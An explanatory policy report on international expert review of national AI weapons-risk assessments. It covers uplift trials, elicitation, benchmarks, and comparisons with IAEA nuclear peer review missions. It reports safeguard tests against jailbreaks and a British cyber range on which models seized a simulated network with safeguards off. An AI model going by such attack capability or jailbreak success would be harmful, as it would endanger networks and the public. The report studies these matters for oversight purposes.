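# International expert review of national AI weapons-risk assessments

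## What would an international review panel do, and why would it not run the tests itself?

Several governments test advanced AI models to find out whether the models could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. Under international expert review, scientists from several countries would read one government's findings, question the officials behind them and judge whether the findings are sound. Foreign experts already do something similar for nuclear safety, greenhouse gas figures and controls on money laundering. As of early December 2026, nobody has set up such a review for AI.

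Suppose state A, home to two large AI developers, reports to other governments that its models give no dangerous help to would-be weapons makers. State B doubts it. People in B use A's models every day, but B's officials have never seen the versions without safeguards, and A will not hand them over. The two governments ask a dozen scientists from other countries to judge A's report.

That report is a national assessment, a government's finding on whether AI models under its jurisdiction give dangerous uplift towards weapons or cyberattacks. The dozen scientists form a review panel, a multinational group of experts that judges national assessments. The panel carries out a document-only review, meaning it relies on written material and answers to questions and runs no model tests of its own.

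Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the same person using other available tools. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a library holds adds little danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls for measuring user uplift for advanced cyber and weapons risks, in addition to checking whether a model follows its usage policy.

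People learn from attempting a task, so a trial has to compare separate groups instead of testing the same people twice. Suppose A gives 50 novices a search engine and another 50 a search engine plus the model, then asks everyone to do a harmless substitute for a laboratory task. If 10 people (20%) succeed in the search-only group and 15 (30%) succeed in the group with the model, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. A could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" for a model that might more than double a novice's chance of success.

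The result also depends on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget or further training. If A's testers had offered only a chat window and a small computing budget, perhaps only 11 people would have succeeded with the model, and measured uplift would have been 2 points. The model would be just as dangerous, but the testing would be weak, meaning that it could miss a dangerous ability.

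B would struggle to settle the matter alone. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to Onmanorama's (2026) summary of a UN scientific panel's July 2026 findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on government-led assessments as uncommon and limited. In *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an August 2026 opinion piece for CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández writes that the United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, and that other governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments or the companies' own claims.

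### Four different jobs

Calls for "international assessment" of AI can mean any of four jobs, and the access each one needs varies enormously.

Summarising science is the most familiar job for an international panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does this with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UN panel does it too. Its 40 experts assess evidence and publish reports but do not set rules or enforce standards (The Next Web, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed dividing this work between a broad UN process, with reports every few years, and a faster expert-led one on the risks of advanced systems. B could learn from either process what researchers know about AI and biological weapons in general, but not whether A's testers did their work properly.

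The review panel's job is to judge the methods and reasoning in a particular government's assessment. It asks which models the government tested and which it left out, whether it considered all the plausible routes to harm, whether the novices in the trial resembled the people the government is worried about, and whether the results support the conclusion. The panel might conclude, for instance, that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of a novice's chances of success.

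If the panel obtained A's models and repeated the trial, its finding would be about the models themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names three main difficulties for countries evaluating one another's models: making sure the right model is being tested, keeping the process secure for both parties, and having tests that work. A panel that only reads A's assessment avoids much of the security problem, but it is less able to confirm which model was tested, because it has to take A's word for it. It also depends on the quality of the tests as much as any tester does.

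Verifying compliance with a treaty is a much larger task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits it into checks on the computing that a state declares and checks for undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors would have to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that evaluation results are genuine. They would also have to account for the use of every known AI data centre and rule out hidden ones. The paper describes six kinds of evidence for this, including security features in chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Of the six, a review panel would have only interviews with staff. If A kept a dangerous model in a hidden data centre, B would still be at risk from it even if the panel's verdict on the declared models was correct.

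Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove that a model scored below some limit on a risk test without showing that the test addresses the policy concern. That question falls to reviewers, because deciding whether A chose a sensible test takes scientific judgement more than access to chips.

### Reasons to leave the testing to others

Some test material is dangerous in itself, because a serious test of whether a model can help with a pathogen has to contain the important steps and the correct answers. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about the purpose and methods of tests, but would withhold weapons and cyber datasets and details of how to get round a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, summarises the Canadian argument and gives two reasons for withholding this material. It could be misused, and it could end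 up in training data, which would make a model look more capable than it is. A central laboratory would gather several countries' most sensitive questions in one place, and its staff would come from countries that do not fully trust one another. A panel that does not handle this material lowers the risk of a leak, but it has to judge a test without seeing all the questions. If A's questions were too easy, a general description of the test may not reveal it.

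Giving outsiders access to the models is harder, because thorough elicitation can require versions without safeguards, and sometimes further training. Under the plan for outside testing in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), testers may need a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer has strong commercial reasons to refuse, and its government may have military ones. Trusted execution environments are a partial technical answer. These are sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and show neither side the other's sensitive data. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon but warned that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues, writing the following year, still thought that states could probably get round most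 chip-level checks until research had advanced substantially. A review panel without access to the models cannot become a route for stealing them, but it also cannot confirm that the model in A's test logs is the one that A's companies sell.

Sovereignty is another reason for the panel not to run the tests itself. The US delegation to a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 warned against centralised control of generative AI, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). An international body that could demand a model, test it and pronounce it dangerous would come close to what the delegation opposed, and several of the leading developers are based in the United States. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, also accept that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A government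 gives up less sovereignty when it submits a report that its own officials wrote, but those officials then decide what goes into the report and can refuse the review altogether.

Reviewing documents also takes fewer resources than running tests, mainly because skilled testers are scarce. According to CEPA, Britain's institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and others rely on its evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. An international laboratory would compete for the same people, and would need computing power, secure premises and volunteers for human trials. A panel that only reviewed documents could manage with part-time experts and a small secretariat. Reviewers who never run tests may lose their sense of how tests go wrong, so the panel would need some members who still run them.

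Speed is probably the weakest of these reasons. An established tester with access can be quick. The British institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos, for example, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, came out within a week. An international laboratory would be delayed earlier, while negotiating access to each model. Reviewers could start on the day A's report arrived but no earlier, and A's developers might have replaced the model by the time the reviewers reached a verdict.

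### Would the panel only add authority to what it is told?

A sceptic would say that, without running its own tests, the panel can do little more than endorse A's account. A's officials write the report, select the records and answer the questions. Once a dozen respected experts had signed the report, B would be worse off than before, because its doubts would look unreasonable.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made a related complaint about the UN panel. Its members warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for their claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for the origin of its evidence, but did not ask it to start testing models.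 A review panel could reasonably face the same demand.

How far the sceptic is right depends on whether the panel can detect a fault in the testing from the written report. Anyone with the four counts from A's trial can calculate that, because the groups were small, the interval reaches +27 points and "no dangerous uplift" does not follow. Poor elicitation is harder to detect. If A's report omits the tools and the computing budget, the panel can object to the omission, but it cannot learn what the model would have done with better tools or a larger budget. And if A's officials made up the counts carefully, the result could look like competent work.

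So a panel that only reads documents is much better placed to find that A has not shown its models are safe than to find that they are safe. Its verdicts would have to be limited to whether A's evidence supports A's conclusion. New tests would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because an international laboratory that found no uplift would face the same doubt about its own elicitation. Scher and Thiergart called the science of evaluations early-stage in 2024, and the UN panel still described evaluation methods as underdeveloped in July 2026. Testing would, however, give B a result that A's officials did not produce, which a document review cannot do.

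### What exists in late 2026

Scientific panels exist, and so does a network through which national testing bodies compare methods and run joint exercises. The most prominent recent political step came at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to the UN's news service, in the text that ran on allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), this would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can take part.

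Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted the framework within a year and said countries needed credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. According to the summary at the top of The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), states could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The same phrase appears in the United Nations text of an earlier speech he gave in Geneva in July.

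The November call is a nonbinding request for talks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so any follow-up falls to his successor and the member states. The call also concerns independent evaluation of models, but it does not specify whether an international body would test the models itself or review tests run by governments.

No government or international organisation has adopted a procedure for reviewing national assessments, and the closest proposals do not set one out. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* suggested a common framework for testing, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. At that dialogue's July meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's delegation asked for comparable risk classifications and for steps towards mutual recognition of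 testing and auditing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, calls for evaluations that outsiders can compare and review. It proposes starting with joint evaluations and exchanges on method, and gradually exploring mutual recognition of results.

Mutual recognition would make B's problem more pressing, because B would be accepting A's results in place of its own and would need a reason to trust them. A review panel could provide that reason, but none of the three proposals includes one.

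The World Internet Conference carried out a desk study of 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found most of them better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical safety and evaluation. One item on its checklist is whether a country has an AI safety institute, which it looked up in the government documents that establish the institute. A country can meet that item even if its institute's tests are poor. The Conference asks readers not to treat the study as a judgement or ranking of any country.

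## What does a national assessment contain, and how much of it comes from AI developers?

National assessments have no standard form, and governments tend to publish them in pieces, if at all. The pieces still follow roughly the same order, starting with a guess about who might attack and ending with a judgment about whether a model would help them. Some of the evidence usually comes from developer-supplied evaluations, which are tests that the company behind the model designed, ran or reported. State A's institute might run a company's questions on its own computers, or copy the company's result into the national report without running anything.

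### From threat model to verdict

The work starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, with what skills and by what steps. This stage involves no measurement. A's officials draw on intelligence, past attacks and expert opinion, and might conclude that they worry most about people with a biology degree and no laboratory of their own. Every later step depends on that choice. The officials would learn little about trained virologists from a trial with complete novices, or about how hard it is to get into a laboratory from questions about laboratory technique.

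Officials then choose which models to test. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg mention an argument that language models mostly spread existing abilities to more people, while specialised biological design tools do more to raise the worst harm anyone could cause. Rules written for one kind of model may not cover the other. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) say the wording of the EU's AI Act leaves it unclear how far the duties for the riskiest general-purpose models apply to biological models such as ESM3. They think it would be better if those duties applied.

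An assessment also needs to identify the exact version of the model, because versions that share a name can differ in ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated attack on a company network. The newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten attempts each, two equally able versions would differ by that much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed an industrial control simulation that no model had passed before, so the improvement was probably real.

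Findings about closed models also go out of date. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If A clears a closed model because its safeguards hold, that may reassure B for only about half a year, until users can get a model with similar ability and remove its safeguards.

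The cheapest measurement is an automated question set, usually called a benchmark. Ho and Berg counted benchmarks as roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the company reports of the time. A computer marks the answers, so the score on those particular questions is fairly reliable. Estimating how a model would do on other, similar questions takes extra statistics, as ExecutiveGov explains in its summary of guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. Judging from the score whether the model could help someone build a weapon requires a much larger inference.

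How much a benchmark score reveals about real risk depends on the questions. One benchmark that Ho and Berg examined tests whether a model can spot artificial errors planted in published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They thought more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems and is designed to exclude anything a person could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and AI models had already beaten them. Ho and Berg took this seriously but still would not infer uplift from question sets alone. They consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little danger, assuming decent elicitation, but find a high score ambiguous. By mid-2025 models were close to full marks on most of the published sets, so those sets could no longer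 distinguish a worrying model from a more worrying one.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge how good the help is. They measure only what they obtained in the time they had, so it is an inference, and often a weak one, that someone else with another month and a better technique would get no further. Ho and Berg complained that company reports often left out who did the red-teaming and how they elicited the model's help, neither of which seems dangerous to publish.

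Trials with human participants, like A's trial with two groups of 50 novices, come closest to measuring uplift itself. They measure the difference between the groups, and assessors infer that it would carry over to a real attempt. Many of the company trials that Ho and Berg looked at were entirely text-based, so they did not capture hands-on skill and barely addressed access to equipment. A trial in a real laboratory, like one that researchers ran with novices in 2025, fills some of these gaps but introduces its own errors. It can overstate uplift if the substitute task is too easy or the laboratory is already equipped, and understate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

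Scoring can also undermine a trial. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at a fivefold increase, or 125%. No result could have reached that threshold if the scale stopped at 100%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether it did, because Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme.

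Safeguard tests measure what a model will do for a user whom its developer wants to stop. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) that the company chose itself, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is less reassuring against an attacker who keeps trying. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real tricks are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts across conversations, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Sudarshan and Righetti's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) confirms that testers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

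The last step is a judgement that depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help make a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could. Before Astra's release, OpenAI similarly said that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber ability. A's officials could look at evidence like this and truthfully write either "no strong evidence of dangerous uplift" or "we cannot rule out dangerous uplift". Ho and Berg in effect wrote both. They found no strong evidence that language models let amateurs develop bioweapons, mostly because the tests revealed so little, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to take precautions anyway.

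### A British cyber test from December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network on which testers can practise attacks safely). AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's defences, so OpenAI, whose models AISI tested, had no apparent role in the design. The models were given only a goal, which was to take administrative control of the research part of a fictional company's network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the designers had not deliberately planted a way in.

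GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), citing the technical paper in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate extends down to about 74%, which is already alarming for most policy purposes.

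AISI also disclosed that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This weakens the claim that the models could get into such a network from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty router, because that older model still failed.

Other limits of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. The range had automated protection but no human or AI defenders, one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. However, AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. Unlike most real networks, the simulated one was small and had no cloud services, and it is hard to say whether this made the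 attack easier or harder.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside testing company Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's findings, since the same model beat Zero Energy 11 times and AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. Most likely, the two testers mean different things by "hardened", though differences in the version tested or in elicitation could also explain the results. The word matters because OpenAI's definition of "Critical" includes carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. A government that accurately quoted only Irregular could therefore reach a milder verdict than one that accurately quoted only AISI.

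Zero Energy tests what a model can do alone. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. The results still imply a large uplift for a person who could not have broken into the network but can start the model and pay $168. This holds only if the person can get the model without its safeguards, which were off throughout the test.

### National practice in 2025 and 2026

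The British government comes closest to running its own tests. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Companies grant this access and can presumably withdraw it. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models so far, with other companies' models to follow, so they cannot support a finding about frontier models in general.

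The American case is less clear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story says the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and it cites two former officials who said the White House wanted informal reports from its staff. Critics fear this could mute findings the industry dislikes, while others expect it to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

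The centre still publishes some of its work. NIST lists 2026 entries on three Chinese open-weight models, one of them released in August, and on joint work with AISI. In November NIST published a draft guide to measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. Outsiders know less about how the government tests American models. Classified benchmarking began in June. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

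The US government is also asking companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. An auditor can bring an outside perspective, but each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for the work.

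In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce the dangers themselves. The EU AI Office then judges whether they have complied. Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. The office therefore works largely from the companies' own documents, much as an international review panel would rely on what governments submit.

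*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 19 October 2026, reports that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the office struggles to compare results between companies. For instance, if one company compares its model with an internet search and another compares its model with an older one, "20% uplift" means something different in each case. GovAI also found that evaluations concentrate on the standard public product. They cover trusted access programmes less consistently, although selected users in these programmes may get a version with a different risk. The office also has limited information about how companies monitor and act on worrying findings, before or after release.

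GovAI makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include a standard format for reporting biological uplift and a specified response for each capability threshold. A standard format would make gaps visible but would not by itself ensure that the tests are good. Some recommendations would need new guidance from the office or a revised Code.

The AI Office has also begun to commission tests. In February 2026 it chose SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI (SecureBio, 2026). GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it may have an interest in recommending better evaluation.

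Much of the accessible evidence for China comes from foreign governments' evaluations of Chinese models. AISI and the American centre have both evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which they could do without permission because the weights are public. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested their models for biological risk. The same was true of xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. That evidence is old and covers only what companies published, so a review panel would have to ask Beijing directly what the companies tested privately and what Chinese government bodies test.

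### What governments need from developers

A government first needs access to the model, and the developer of a closed model decides which version it gets, when and for how long. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test versions of the Astra models without cyber safeguards. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that outside testers often lacked the latest models before release. An institute that receives a model three days before launch has far less time for elicitation than one that has it for two months, but both may run the same tests, and their reports could look identical.

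Governments can design their own tests, as AISI did, but there are few test designers. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, whose results companies report, and has won contracts to develop biological evaluations for both the American centre and the EU AI Office. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it means that company, American and European results could all share a blind spot. A panel that treated them as three independent confirmations would be overconfident.

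The computing budget can limit an assessment even when a single run is cheap. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, which any government could afford, but they cover only one way of running the model. A serious search through different tools, prompts and budgets might take hundreds or thousands of runs, and further training adds to the cost. If the developer provides the computing for free, it also gains some say over how thoroughly the government can test the model.

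Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. A test with safeguards off estimates what the model could do if they failed or if someone stole the weights, while a test with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer could get today. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate and AISI's twelve successes out of twelve are both relevant to whether Astra models are dangerous, and neither result invalidates the other. A national report that included only one of them could make the models look well controlled or out of control, depending on which it included.

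Governments depend on developers most when they accept a result as reported. A's officials may have a company's summary of its human trial but no transcripts, marking scheme or list of participants who dropped out. They can then check little more than whether the summary is consistent. Once they put the figure in a national assessment, it looks like a government finding, although no official has verified the trial behind it.

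### When to rely on a developer's evidence

Governments still have good reasons to use company evidence. Developers have the weights, can run versions that no outsider will see, and can test a model during training. Their engineers usually know best which tools and prompts bring out its abilities. They also work faster than all but a few government bodies could. Ho and Berg recognized that a company might not use outside evaluators at all because running the evaluations in-house is simpler. A government that refused all developer-supplied evaluations would often end up with later, weaker tests, and could miss dangers that the company had already found.

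AI companies also have a clear conflict of interest. Finding a dangerous ability can delay a release or oblige a company to pay for more protection, so Ho and Berg argue that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. A team can test too little without lying, for example by no longer improving its prompts once the score is comfortably below the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. Some outside organisations have begun reviewing companies' risk reports.

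Still, companies do report bad news about their own models. Of the eight companies that Ho and Berg compared, Anthropic published the most about its biological tests, and it said it could not rule out the danger. This suggests that the direction of a result should affect how much weight it gets. When a developer reports that its model can do something dangerous, a government can usually treat that as the least the model can do, with some allowance for companies that like their products to sound powerful. A claim that a model cannot do something depends on how hard the company tried to make it do so, and officials should want their own test or at least the underlying records (test logs, transcripts, scoring sheets and participant data).

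A review panel could only apply that distinction if the national report kept the origins of its results apart. NIST's own draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, admitted in early 2026 that consistent practices for transparency and reproducibility were "only beginning to emerge", so nobody should expect this to happen by default. For each result, the report should disclose:

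- who designed the test, who ran it and who scored it, and whether any of them also worked for the developer or for another government
- the exact model version, the date of the test, how long testers had access, and how that version differs from the one on sale
- which safeguards were on
- the tools, prompts, computing budget and further training that testers used, and who paid for the computing
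- the number of attempts or participants, including stopped runs and dropouts
- the comparison group, the range of possible scores and the threshold, with the date on which someone set that threshold
- whether officials saw the underlying records, repeated any part of the test, or relied on a summary
- any right the developer had to edit or withhold the result
- known errors, and which way they probably moved the result

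Most of this should be safe to share, since none of it requires revealing the dangerous questions or answers. For A's trial, the entry might read: "The developer designed and ran this trial in March on a version it later retrained. Our institute received a four-page summary, asked for the transcripts and did not get them." A reader in state B would learn more from those two sentences than from the statement that the trial found no significant uplift.

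## How do nuclear peer review missions work, and do they find serious weaknesses?

Even if state A disclosed all of this about its tests, reviewers would need something to compare it with. Nuclear safety reviewers use detailed safety standards published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that reports to the United Nations. When a country asks, the IAEA sends foreign experts to compare the country's arrangements with these standards. It has run these peer review missions since 1983, and a major accident has since shown what one of them got right and wrong.

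### Plants, guards and regulators

The oldest programme, the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), sends teams to individual power plants. The IAEA created it in 1982, after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. By October 2021 it had carried out 211 missions at 118 plants in 37 countries (IAEA, 2021). A team spends three weeks on site interviewing staff, reading documents and watching whether people follow the plant's own rules. The IAEA starts planning about a year ahead, issues the report within three months and sends three or four reviewers back after about 18 months.

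International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) missions deal with theft and sabotage. They compare a country's protection of nuclear material with international agreements and IAEA guidance. A team can be as small as a leader and three specialists, according to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service* entry for IPPAS. By the hundredth mission, in Zambia, IPPAS teams had reviewed 60 countries, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. The IAEA keeps these missions more confidential, and opens even its database of good practices only to government-designated contacts.

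The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) covers the national regulator and the laws it works under. An IRRS team judges how well the government checks the country's reactors, not whether the reactors are safe. This makes it the closest nuclear counterpart to a panel that would judge how well A's officials test AI models. Teams have 8 to 20 reviewers and stay for 5 to 15 days, according to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service* entry for IRRS.

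Peer review missions differ from the IAEA's better-known safeguards inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards inspections, which check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A country that breaks the rules can be reported to the UN Security Council. Peer review missions don't check compliance with a treaty, and they carry no penalty. The IAEA describes an OSART mission as "neither a regulatory inspection nor audit", and the host plant can have the topics tailored to its wishes.

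### One mission, from invitation to report

The IRRS mission to Japan in June 2007 followed much the same steps as missions do now. Japan asked the reviewers to cover its regulation of nuclear power plants but not radiation protection, according to the IAEA's mission report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then assessed itself against the IAEA's requirements by answering a questionnaire, and sent the reviewers its answers with a large collection of laws and internal documents. In February, three outside experts and two IAEA staff spent four days in Tokyo, checking whether the self-assessment was complete and choosing a dozen topics for the main visit.

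The IAEA finds reviewers by inviting individuals or by asking governments for experts in a particular field. Most are senior regulators, and the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that, where possible, the majority should have served on an earlier mission. The team sent to Japan had ten experts from nine countries, including the United States, China and Britain. Its leader, André-Claude Lacoste, headed the French regulator, and France had hosted the first full IRRS mission the year before Japan's.

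The reviewers spent three days going through the topics with Japanese officials. On the fourth day, some watched an inspection at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant while others interviewed nuclear agencies and industry bodies. The planners had wanted the team to have "sufficient contact with reality" and had suggested that it also meet local governments and NGOs. The team and NISA agreed on the list of visits, and those that took place did not include local governments or NGOs.

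At midday on Friday the team gave NISA a draft. Officials had the afternoon to study it, and the two sides went through it that evening and the next day. Reviewing the draft lets the host correct mistakes and presumably also argue for gentler wording.

Reviewers have to cite a standard or a similar commitment for each finding. They make a recommendation when something the IAEA's safety requirements call for is missing, incomplete or badly implemented. They make a suggestion when they see a possible improvement, often where the host already complies, and word it as "should consider" instead of "should". They record a good practice when an arrangement is good enough for other countries to copy.

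The mission to Japan made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions and identified 17 good practices. In 2010, a team of 20 spent two weeks in the United States and made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and identified 25 good practices, according to the US regulator, the NRC. Britain received 24 recommendations in 2019. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the three regulators, and the IAEA warns readers of its mission reports against using them that way. The British mission, for example, covered 15 regulatory bodies.

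The host country decides whether to publish the mission's report. Britain planned to release its report only if ministers agreed, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019).

### What the 2007 team saw in Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 180 experts from 42 countries worked on the IAEA's investigation, published in 2015 as *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. They examined the same regulatory system that Lacoste's team had reviewed less than four years before the accident.

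The 2007 team was too generous about NISA's independence. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The reviewers described this in their report, and in February they had heard a NISA presentation that listed "Effective independence of the regulatory body" as a key topic. They still concluded that NISA was "effectively independent", as the standards required, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

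As late as June 2011, an IAEA fact-finding team asked only that regulatory systems ensure that "regulatory independence and clarity of roles are preserved", which left open whether NISA had ever been independent. By 2015 the IAEA thought it evident that NISA had lacked legal independence. Both statements could be true, since an agency can act independently without a law that guarantees it. But the later investigators treated the lack of legal independence as more than a technicality, because one minister was responsible both for nuclear energy policy and for punishing companies that broke safety rules.

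The team did better on accidents more severe than a plant is designed to withstand. It noticed that Japan had no legal rules for them and that power companies took precautions voluntarily, but it only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. According to the 2015 investigators, no effective action followed.

The 2007 mission also suggested that the safety reviews power companies carried out every ten years should be more comprehensive, and that all the conclusions should go to NISA. The existing reviews did not reassess natural hazards. Fukushima Daiichi's original licence assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres, and the plant's owner had still not finished a re-evaluation that NISA had requested in 2006. The IAEA investigators thought that more rigorous reviews would have given the company and the regulator a formal occasion to reassess the hazard. This does not mean that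 the reviews would have prevented the accident, and none of the mission's 28 recommendations and suggestions mentions tsunamis.

The team's firmest relevant finding was that Japanese law let inspectors in only at prescribed times. The team recommended giving them the authority to inspect at any time. Japan made inspections somewhat more flexible in 2009, but the law still fixed their type and frequency when the accident happened.

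In January 2016 another IRRS team told Japan's new regulator much the same thing. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted that team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the problem and Japan had never acted, according to Claims Journal (2016). By the follow-up visit in January 2020, more than 12 years after the 2007 mission and only after a nuclear disaster, inspectors had gained the right to arrive unannounced at any time, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

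The summary of the IAEA's 2007 report included none of this. The reviewers gave five matters high priority, including NISA's staffing plans, its management system and its relations with industry, but not severe accidents or inspectors' access.

The mission found serious weaknesses, but it ranked them too low and could not make Japan act. The IAEA investigators' list of safety missions to Japan includes no follow-up to this one, so it seems no one returned to check before the accident. IRRS was only about a year old in 2007, and the IAEA has since rewritten its instructions to teams, most recently in its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018).

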